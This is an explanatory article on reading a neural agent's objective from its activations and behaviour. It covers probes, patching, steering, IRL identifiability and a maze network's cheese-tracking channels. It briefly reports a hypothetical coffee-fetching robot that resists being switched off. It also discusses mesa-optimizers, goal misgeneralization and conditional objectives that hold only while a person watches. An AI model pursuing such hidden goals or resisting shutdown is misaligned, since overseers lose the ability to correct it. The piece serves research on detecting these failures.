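# Inferring an agent's objective from its internal planning representations

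## What it means to read an objective from activations

Inferring an agent's objective from its internal planning representations is a problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A network that drives a robot or plays a game turns each observation into an action through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Most attempts to infer such a system's objective use only its actions. Interpretability researchers also search its activations for the place it is heading, the moves it will make on the way, or a running measure of how well it is doing.

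If a network moves a robot towards a cup, reading its objective means determining from its activations whether the cup is its goal. In comparable systems, researchers have found activations that encode the positions of objects and, in a few cases, whole routes. Neither finding identifies the goal by itself, because a robot with a different goal could need the same position and route.

Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent that keeps failing at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. They add that a system with the wrong goal may behave well as long as good behaviour serves that goal.

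### Reward, objective, belief, plan and value

Suppose engineers train a network to run a kitchen robot. Their training program awards one point whenever a cup arrives on the table and nothing otherwise. This scoring rule is the reward function. It is used only during training, so the engineers can switch it off afterwards without changing how the robot moves.

The robot's objective is the outcome its choices serve to bring about. The engineers hope the objective is a cup on the table, but if every cup in training was red, it might be a red thing on the table.

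Here, a belief is the network's internal record of the state of the world, such as where the cup is. If someone moves the cup from the shelf to the sink while a robot faces the other way, the robot may drive to the shelf to get it. An observer who ignored the robot's belief might conclude that its objective was to reach the shelf. Arghal and colleagues account for this in their tests, where a move that is wrong on the real map can be right on the agent's inaccurate map.

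The robot's plan is its series of moves: go round the chair, open the cupboard, grip the cup, turn, and drive to the table. A new obstacle changes the plan but not the objective. Plans also contain outcomes that matter only because of what they lead to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for which outcomes an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Suppose a person promises to bring the cup whatever the robot does. If the robot would then stay put, the cup's arrival was the reason for the trip. The scratches its wheels leave on the floor fail the test, because guaranteeing them would give the robot no reason to stay. However, intermediate steps pass the test. In one of the paper's examples, a coffee-fetching robot intentionally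 acquires the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off, all to get the coffee. So an outcome that appears in a plan, and that the robot demonstrably works towards, may still be only a means.

Value is a measure of how good a state or outcome is by some standard. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, the usual standard is the value function, which gives the total future reward expected from a state, with later reward counting for less. A robot holding the cup a metre from the table has earned no points yet, but the value of its state is high. Some training methods give the network a separate output, called a value head or critic, that predicts this value. The robot's actions need not depend on that output.

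### Why the training reward does not settle the objective

Training scores a network's outputs and keeps changes that raise the score, regardless of why they raise it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is an influential account built on this point. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. The trained network may also run a search of its own. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion that guides its search the mesa-objective. The base objective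 is the criterion that guides training, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward.

If the mesa-optimizer acts optimally by its own lights, the relation between the two is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ its policy, which maps observations to probabilities over actions. Training chooses $\theta$ by how well the policy scores on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ affects that score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions in training get the same score.

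Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward in those mazes. The two objectives lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent then heads competently for the red objects, this is goal misgeneralization, which means skillfully pursuing a goal in new situations that the training did not intend.

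In another, subtler example of theirs, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will behave identically. The training data show which objective is rewarded, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training can't separate the two agents because it depends on their behaviour.

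False beliefs can also hide a wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

These were hypothetical cases, and Hubinger and colleagues left open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, have since presented a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban as a concrete mesa-optimizer. Many networks may choose well without explicit search, and a looser definition covers them too. *High-level interpretability*, a research agenda posted on the Alignment Forum, defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses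 to select actions leading to the target outcome. By this definition, even a thermostat has an internal objective, which is its stored room temperature. The looser definition suits the study of activations better because researchers can look for a network's objective without first proving that it runs a search.

Watching a robot for longer narrows down its objective only up to a point. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but several reward functions generally fit that behaviour even with unlimited data.

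### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To build one for the kitchen robot, a researcher runs the robot in thousands of kitchens, records the activations at some layer along with the cup's true position, and trains a classifier to predict the position from the activations. If the classifier can then locate the cup in new kitchens, that layer contains information about the cup's position in a form the classifier can extract.

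Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it, and the same applies to the robot. The network and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy does not show how the network reaches its output. Belinkov describes experiments in which the probed property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks.

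Even the claim that activations contain the cup's position needs care, because the robot's camera image already contains it. Activations computed from an image cannot hold more information about the cup than the image does, but a probe can show that the network has made the position easier to read. The natural control is to run the same probe on the raw input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) made this comparison on a Sokoban agent, and probes on the activations predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes on the board.

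Another control replaces the trained network with a randomly initialised one of the same architecture. Random layers still preserve much of the input, so probes can find information in them without any training. In the *High-level interpretability* experiments, for instance, probes on an untrained maze network located a piece of cheese better than chance. Only the improvement over the untrained network can be attributed to training.

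A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe has learned in training rather than what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task that replaces the true labels with random ones, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on cup positions and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence that the activations represent cup positions. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly. Hewitt and Liang designed the test for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to other kinds of property.

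A probe's failure to find an objective is weak evidence that the activations don't encode it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that low probe accuracy does not support the conclusion "not encoded". They recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

### Patching

The first such test is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. For the kitchen robot, an experimenter would use two kitchens that differ only in whether the cup is on the left or the right. They would run the network on the kitchen with the cup on the right and save its activations. They would then run it on the other kitchen, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place in the network with the saved ones. If the robot now turns right, that place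 carries information that affects the output.

Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. Suppose a robot turns right only if components A and B both signal "right". Restoring A alone then does nothing, while corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does nothing, so a researcher who corrupts one component at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

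The conclusion also depends on how the two inputs differ. In the two kitchens above, a red object moved whenever the cup did, so a cup signal and a red-object signal would give the same result. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to a position that altered a strong network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. This focused the test on whatever the strong network computes beyond simple pattern-matching.

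Most studies patch one place at a time, and Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this can miss. Let component A feed component B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers $a$ and $b$. In the simplest case, patching A makes B follow along a line $b = ma + c$, while patching B leaves A at its original value $a_0$. Now take any hypothesis about how the network's output depends on $a$ and $b$, and add to it a multiple of

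$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

This term is zero in every state the two experiments reach, so the old and new hypotheses fit the data equally well. Patching A and B together would distinguish them. For hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less, patching one component at a time leaves 30.0% of the dimensions of the hypothesis space untested when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five.

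Kadu and colleagues never found complete blindness of this kind in 185 runs on three language models, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of those runs, the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, under joint patching. This matters for reading objectives because a conditional objective, such as fetching the cup only while a person is in the room, could take the form of such an interaction.

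### Steering

Steering changes the activations by hand. Researchers commonly average the activations over cases of one kind, subtract the average over cases of another, and add the resulting vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at some layer while the network runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly we apply the vector $v$. If $v$ stands for "cup by the window" and adding it makes the robot drive to the window when no cup is there, the representation influences behaviour as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector can disturb several features at once, work through a pathway the network does not normally use, or fail outside the setting where it was found.

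A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a network, so as a basic control, researchers compare the chosen vector with random vectors of the same size or with the weights of an untrained probe. Kadu and colleagues checked their tenfold ratios against 200 random directions in each run, because random directions sometimes gave ratios close to ten as well.

Even a clean steering result does not identify the robot's objective. When the robot drives to the empty window, it has, in effect, received a false belief about where the cup is, but its objective has not changed. The experiment shows only that the objective makes use of the cup's location.

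### What counts as evidence of an objective

Published studies offer roughly three kinds of evidence. The first is a goal-location encoding, meaning activations that encode the position of something the agent may be heading for. A robot needs a cup's position whether it is fetching the cup or avoiding it, and *High-level interpretability* reports that its probes cannot distinguish going to the cheese from avoiding it.

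Plans provide more evidence about an agent's objective because they have a direction. A plan target is the future state, move or word that an internal plan leads to. If a decoded plan leads to the cup and then to the table, we can rule out that the agent is trying to avoid the cup, but it could still be interested in red things generally, or reaching the table could be a step towards a further goal.

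Value-like signals are activations that rise and fall with how good a state or option is by some standard. They come closest to what people mean by wanting. But a signal that rises as the robot nears the table with its cup might track expected reward, the chance of success or the distance left, and the robot's choices may not depend on it.

Every case therefore requires asking which rival objectives would have produced the same evidence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies a weakness here that behavioural and internal methods share: both assume that someone can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. That may go too far, since patching and steering can show that some models are wrong. However, the objection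 to relying on a list of goals holds. Researchers can compare a probe for cups with a probe for red things, but this does not rule out an objective that nobody thought to test for.

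## What behaviour leaves undetermined, and what a value signal would add

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) considers every reward function definable on the agent's states and actions, rather than a hand-written list of goals, and keeps those that would explain the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a simple version in which the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows its whole policy. Even then, a large set of reward functions fits the same policy, a problem they called degeneracy.

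Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a$ and $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$ and under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state if the agent follows its policy, so the inequality means that departing from the policy for a single step never leads to a better state on average.

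A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always satisfies the inequality, because it makes every behaviour optimal, including the one observed. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out constant rewards.

Ng and Russell chose, from the many candidate rewards, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Amin and Singh describe an added term that favours rewards equal to zero in most states. Each rule selects a reward, but the behaviour is not evidence for that reward over the others that fit.

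Even with constant rewards excluded, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a small maze takes a shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the trip. Both reward functions produce the same routes in this maze, but the routes could differ if the walls were moved.

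### One corridor, two rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a whole family of reward changes that leave the best policy alone. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

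This is potential shaping. It is harmless because the additions cancel. Over a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted additions are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All courses of action from $s_0$ lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplying by a positive number may alter the best policy.

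A robot moves along a corridor from A to B to G, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first reward function gives 10 for entering G and 0 for everything else. Shaping this reward with $\Phi(B) = 5$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the step from A to B and subtracts 5 from the step from B to G.

| | First reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
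| Moving from B to G | 10 | 5 |
| Waiting at B for a step | 0 | −0.5 |
| Going back from B to A | 0 | −5 |
| Value of being at A | 9 | 9 |
| Value of being at B | 10 | 5 |

The robot should walk straight to G under either reward, and the differences in value between its actions are also the same. At B, moving on is worth 10 under the first reward and waiting a step first is worth 9. Under the shaped reward, these actions are worth 5 and 4. So even an observer who could measure how strongly the robot prefers one action to another would learn nothing about which reward it has.

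The two rewards express the same objective only while the discount factor stays at 0.9. Suppose A also has a side exit that ends the run and gives a reward of 6. At a discount factor of 0.9, going on to G is worth 9 under both rewards, so the robot ignores the exit. At 0.5, going on is worth only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ under the first reward, so the robot takes the exit. Under the shaped reward, going on is worth $4.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7$, so the robot still walks to G.

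### What more experiments recover

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much is missing. Their agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight $\lambda$, and so takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Its policy reveals how much worse each action is than the others, which a strictly optimal agent's policy does not. For such an agent, they proved that any function $v$ on the states can be the value function, and that each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward consistent with the observed policy:

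$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. We can check this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ of them. The $n$ missing numbers are the values of the $n$ states. In Cao and colleagues' words, the policy "gives us no direct information about the value function".

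If two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in environments that work differently enough, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The side exit example shows why a second discount factor helps. A deadline can also help, because an agent's policy changes as its time runs out. Cao and colleagues prove that observing these changes determines the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows the value of the final state, and the available actions lead to varied enough routes.

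Changing the environment helps only if the reward depends on the state and the action, regardless of what the action leads to, as Cao and colleagues assume. The shaped reward then gives the robot 4.5 for moving forward at A, even if a barrier stops it from reaching B. A robot with the shaped reward would push against the barrier for ever, for a discounted total of $4.5/(1-0.9) = 45$, while a robot with the first reward would take the side exit. If the reward instead depends on the transition, the robot has to arrive at B to receive anything. Pushing at the barrier then gives nothing under either reward, and both robots leave by the exit. Shaping of this kind preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor, so no arrangement of barriers could make the two robots behave differently. An experimenter can easily move barriers but has no obvious way to change the discount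 factor of a trained network.

Amin and Singh make the stronger assumption that reward depends on the state alone, and get a stronger result. They imagine an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and entering a lottery over the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, and the odds at that point give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. The reward's scale and zero point remain unknown, but Amin and Singh regard these as just a choice of units.

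They also considered an experimenter who can only build walls. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best of many attempts at standard IRL still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. To address this, they use an algorithm that chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as it can.

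Arghal and colleagues doubt that such guarantees apply to agents built on language models. The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, sees its whole environment and keeps the same goal in every new one, and that the observer can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that bounds what behaviour can reveal when the agent's internal model of the world is inaccurate, or when circumstances differ from those the observer has seen. For instance, a robot may take the side exit only because it believes the way to G is blocked, and a probe for its beliefs might reveal this.

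### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the agent's reward and $p$ is the planner that turns a reward into a policy, with all its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Without some assumption about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward, because the planner could be one that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$.

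The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and argue that this favours useless answers. For the robot that walks to G, three pairs are especially short:

- a planner that always walks towards G, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the robot in fact does;
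- a planner that takes whichever action pays least at once, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the robot in fact does.

Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. These three pairs add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. Simplicity also doesn't determine the sign of the reward. Suppose the true pair is a competent planner and a reward of 10 for reaching G. A planner that minimises its reward, paired with a reward of −10 for reaching G, is about equally simple and produces the same walk.

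Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge weaknesses in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest. They also offer only qualitative reasons for thinking that the explanation we would accept for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. People have many uneven biases, and judgements about what counts as a mistake differ between cultures and even within one person from day to day. The true explanation for a small robot in a corridor may well be simple, but it would still have to compete with the three pairs above and with its own reversal.

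Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about what a sensible planner looks like, which no amount of behaviour can supply. With a good assumption, an observer can infer goals even from failures, as Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) do in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. In one of their cases, an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors uses its first key to get closer, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys, and gets stuck. Their method assumes that the agent searches for a plan within a limited budget, carries out the partial plan it finds, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The method tracks many guesses about the goal and current plan at once, and drops those that fit the agent's movements badly. It outperformed an IRL method that treats mistakes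 as random noise. However, the observer still has to supply the set of possible goals, and an agent that fails for some other reason could mislead the method.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far the assumed planner can differ from the real one before the inferred reward is wrong, given unlimited data. An observer who assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal has no margin for error. It is safer to assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its probability of picking an action rises exponentially with that action's value. The observer will then infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the inferred reward also has to rank every other policy correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how random the agent is.

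None of the standard assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment responds to actions. For example, suppose an observer knows that the side exit pays 6, sees the robot walk past it to G, and assumes a discount factor of 0.5. Going on must be worth at least 6, so if only G pays anything, G must be worth at least 12. The observer would predict that the robot at B will turn down an exit worth 11. But the robot values G at 10, so it would take the exit. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, because people usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out afterwards which one an agent used. They add that a nearly correct discount factor presumably gives a nearly correct answer, but their all-or-nothing analysis doesn't cover this case.

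Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who knows everything about an agent's behaviour and nothing about its workings. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the internals. If the network computes a score for each option and takes the highest-scoring one, they might find that computation in its activations and rule out a planner that ignores its reward. This would not fully solve the problem, because explanations of a network's internals may also fail to be unique, but it would give researchers evidence about the planner, which someone who observes only behaviour has to make assumptions about.

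### What the values would settle

In the corridor, the value of being at B tells the two rewards apart. The value of a state is the reward for the agent's next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so

$$r = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

If an observer reads values of 9 at A and 10 at B, the reward for the step from A to B must be $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, and the reward for the step from B to G must be 10. If the values are 9 and 5, the rewards are $9 - 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and 5. These are the two original reward functions. Reading the values supplies the $n$ numbers that Cao and colleagues showed to be missing from the policy, without needing a second environment or a second discount factor.

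However, this calculation works only for steps that the robot takes. For other steps, the values give only an upper limit on the reward, as follows from Skalse and Abate's description of the rewards that share an optimal policy. An observer who reads a value of 10 at B can tell that the reward for waiting there for a step is less than $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, since otherwise the robot would have no reason to leave. The reward could be anything below that, such as 0 or −100. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what an agent would avoid. To overcome it, the observer would need the value that the agent assigns to each action, including the ones it rejects. If the agent acts somewhat at random, the observer can get these values from the action probabilities, given $\lambda$.

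Failing to find a value signal is only weak evidence that the robot isn't trying to reach G. Suppose we shape the first reward using its own values as the potential, so that $\Phi(A) = 9$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$. Both steps towards G then give a reward of exactly 0, and waiting at B gives −1. The robot still walks to G, but the value of every state is now 0. An interpretability researcher looking for activations that rise on the way to G might find none, although this robot behaves exactly like the others.

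### When the calculation goes wrong

The formula requires the agent's own discount factor. If the observer assumes $\hat\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$, every inferred reward is off by $(\gamma - \hat\gamma)V(s')$. Assuming no discounting ($\hat\gamma = 1$) turns the first reward for the step from A to B into $9 - 10 = -1$, so the robot seems to dislike walking when it only prefers its reward sooner. Assuming 0.5 gives $9 - 5 = 4$, a bonus that doesn't exist. These errors matter when the question is whether an agent minds extra steps, as it is for a Sokoban agent whose training slightly penalised every move.

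The observer also needs to know how the signal relates to value. Suppose that an activation $h$ equals $cV + d$ for some unknown positive $c$ and some unknown $d$. The formula then gives

$$h(s) - \gamma h(s') = c\,r + d(1-\gamma)$$

The factor $c$ only changes the units. The constant $d(1-\gamma)$ does not affect the agent's choices in the endless tasks that Cao and colleagues and Amin and Singh study, because an agent that never stops collects it whatever it does. In a task that ends, the constant can reverse the apparent objective. With $c = 1$ and $d = 20$, the readings at A, B and G are 29, 30 and 20, so the observer infers a reward of 2 for each ordinary step and 12 for entering G. An agent with that reward would do better to wait at B for ever, which is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, than to enter G and end the run for 12. Knowing the true value of one state is enough to prevent this mistake.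 For example, the observer may know that nothing follows G, so G's value must be 0.

Worse, the activation may not be linear in value. An activation equal to $V^2/10$ always rises and falls with value, but it is 8.1 at A and 10 at B. The formula then gives $-0.9$ for the step from A to B, another false penalty. Showing only that an activation rises with value is therefore not enough to recover a reward, though a probe that does so may still show which of two states the agent rates more highly.

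Values can also depend on how the agent was trained. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners: one that receives rewards shaped by a potential, and one that receives the plain rewards but starts with value estimates equal to the potential. Wiewiora proves that both make the same updates throughout learning and, for a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably. Suppose the second learner starts in the corridor with an estimate of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere. Before it has learned anything, the formula gives −4.5 for the step to B and 5 for entering G, though the learner never received either reward. This error disappears as the estimates converge. A researcher with a trained network has to judge whether they did converge, especially in states that the agent rarely visited during training.

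Most importantly, the agent must choose its actions by the signal. Applying the formula to an accurate value head returns the training reward, which the engineers already know, regardless of what the policy has come to pursue. A researcher could test this condition in the corridor by leaving the robot at A and gradually raising the signal for the side exit. If the robot chooses by the signal, it should switch to the exit once the exit's signal exceeds the signal for walking on to G. If it ignores the change, the signal may still predict reward very well, but it gives no information about what the robot is trying to bring about.

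## A maze network that tracks the cheese

Researchers have looked for an objective inside a real network that faces a choice similar to that of the imaginary robot in the corridor. The network moves a mouse through mazes that contain a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it and showed that such networks can learn to steer the mouse to the wrong place. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, then searched the network's activations for what the mouse is heading for.

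### Training with the cheese in one corner

A program generates each maze at random on a grid of up to 25 by 25 squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. At every step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse up, down, left or right or keeps it in place. The network has no memory, so each action depends only on the current picture. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture.

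Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen of these networks. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. When the cheese never moved in training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese placed anywhere else. Larger training regions made the mouse better at finding cheese in arbitrary places, but it kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large.

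Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 network. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse this network controls sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes passes the turn to it and continues towards the top right. The mouse navigates well in both cases, so when it misses the cheese, the cause is goal misgeneralization, not a lack of skill.

The 5×5 case differs from the red doors of Hubinger and colleagues, where both candidate objectives earned the same reward throughout training. The cheese could be on any open square of the region, so a mouse that only walked to the corner square would often have missed it. The training reward therefore counted against pure corner-seeking, but the network still learned some of it. The team first described the work in an online post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer,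 Turner and colleagues, 2023). In the comments, one of them used this result to argue against the idea that training first selects the goals that maximise reward, and that the network's other tendencies only decide between goals that tie. A reader replied that hardly anyone believes this, since training would then nearly always produce a network that had memorised its training data.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

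In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore kept only mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They also dropped mazes with cheese inside the 5×5 region, which left 5,239 runs.

They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese. With only three distances as inputs, the model was correct in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese would have been correct in 71.4%.

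| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. They emphasize the third distance because an agent that wants its reward soon should count steps, and how close the cheese is through a wall shouldn't matter to it. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, though. Dropping the distance lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the same regression on thirteen of the networks, its coefficient was zero for three and had the opposite sign for one. Mini and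 colleagues say they are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters far more. The original post shows one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. This is hard to explain with a reward function that assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, because the mouse refuses the shorter detour.

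The network may give less weight to cheese far from the corner, or it may detect such cheese less reliably because training never put any there. The mouse's route alone can't distinguish the first explanation, which is about the objective, from the second, which is about perception.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes shows how easily the two can be confused. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, as though its objective were to reach something yellow. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of this maze and traces the apparent preference to how the agents detect the goal object. Computer images store red, green and blue values separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green.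 An agent that detects the yellow line by its green component will also detect a yellow gem, but it may not detect a red line.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the maze network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through the channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. If the cheese moves left, the positive patch moves left too. The team found ten more channels that visibly follow the cheese.

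They picked these channels by eye, so the evidence that the channels matter comes from a form of activation patching they call resampling. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even though the walls are different. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were there.

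Both predictions roughly hold. Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure would be zero, so they also carry other information about the maze.

Mini and colleagues also averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, with less favourable results. Resampling the eleven cheese channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its place was random. For eleven randomly chosen other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. So the cheese's position matters for the cheese channels and not for the others, but most of the effect of resampling the cheese channels is unrelated to the cheese. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat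 weaker than their hypothesis predicts and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. The average also gives a square in a plain corridor the same weight as a decision square, where the cheese's position is most likely to matter.

When the replaced values came from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway, much as it often ignores real cheese that far away.

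### Moving the target by hand

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned on one maze, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, even when that meant passing real cheese.

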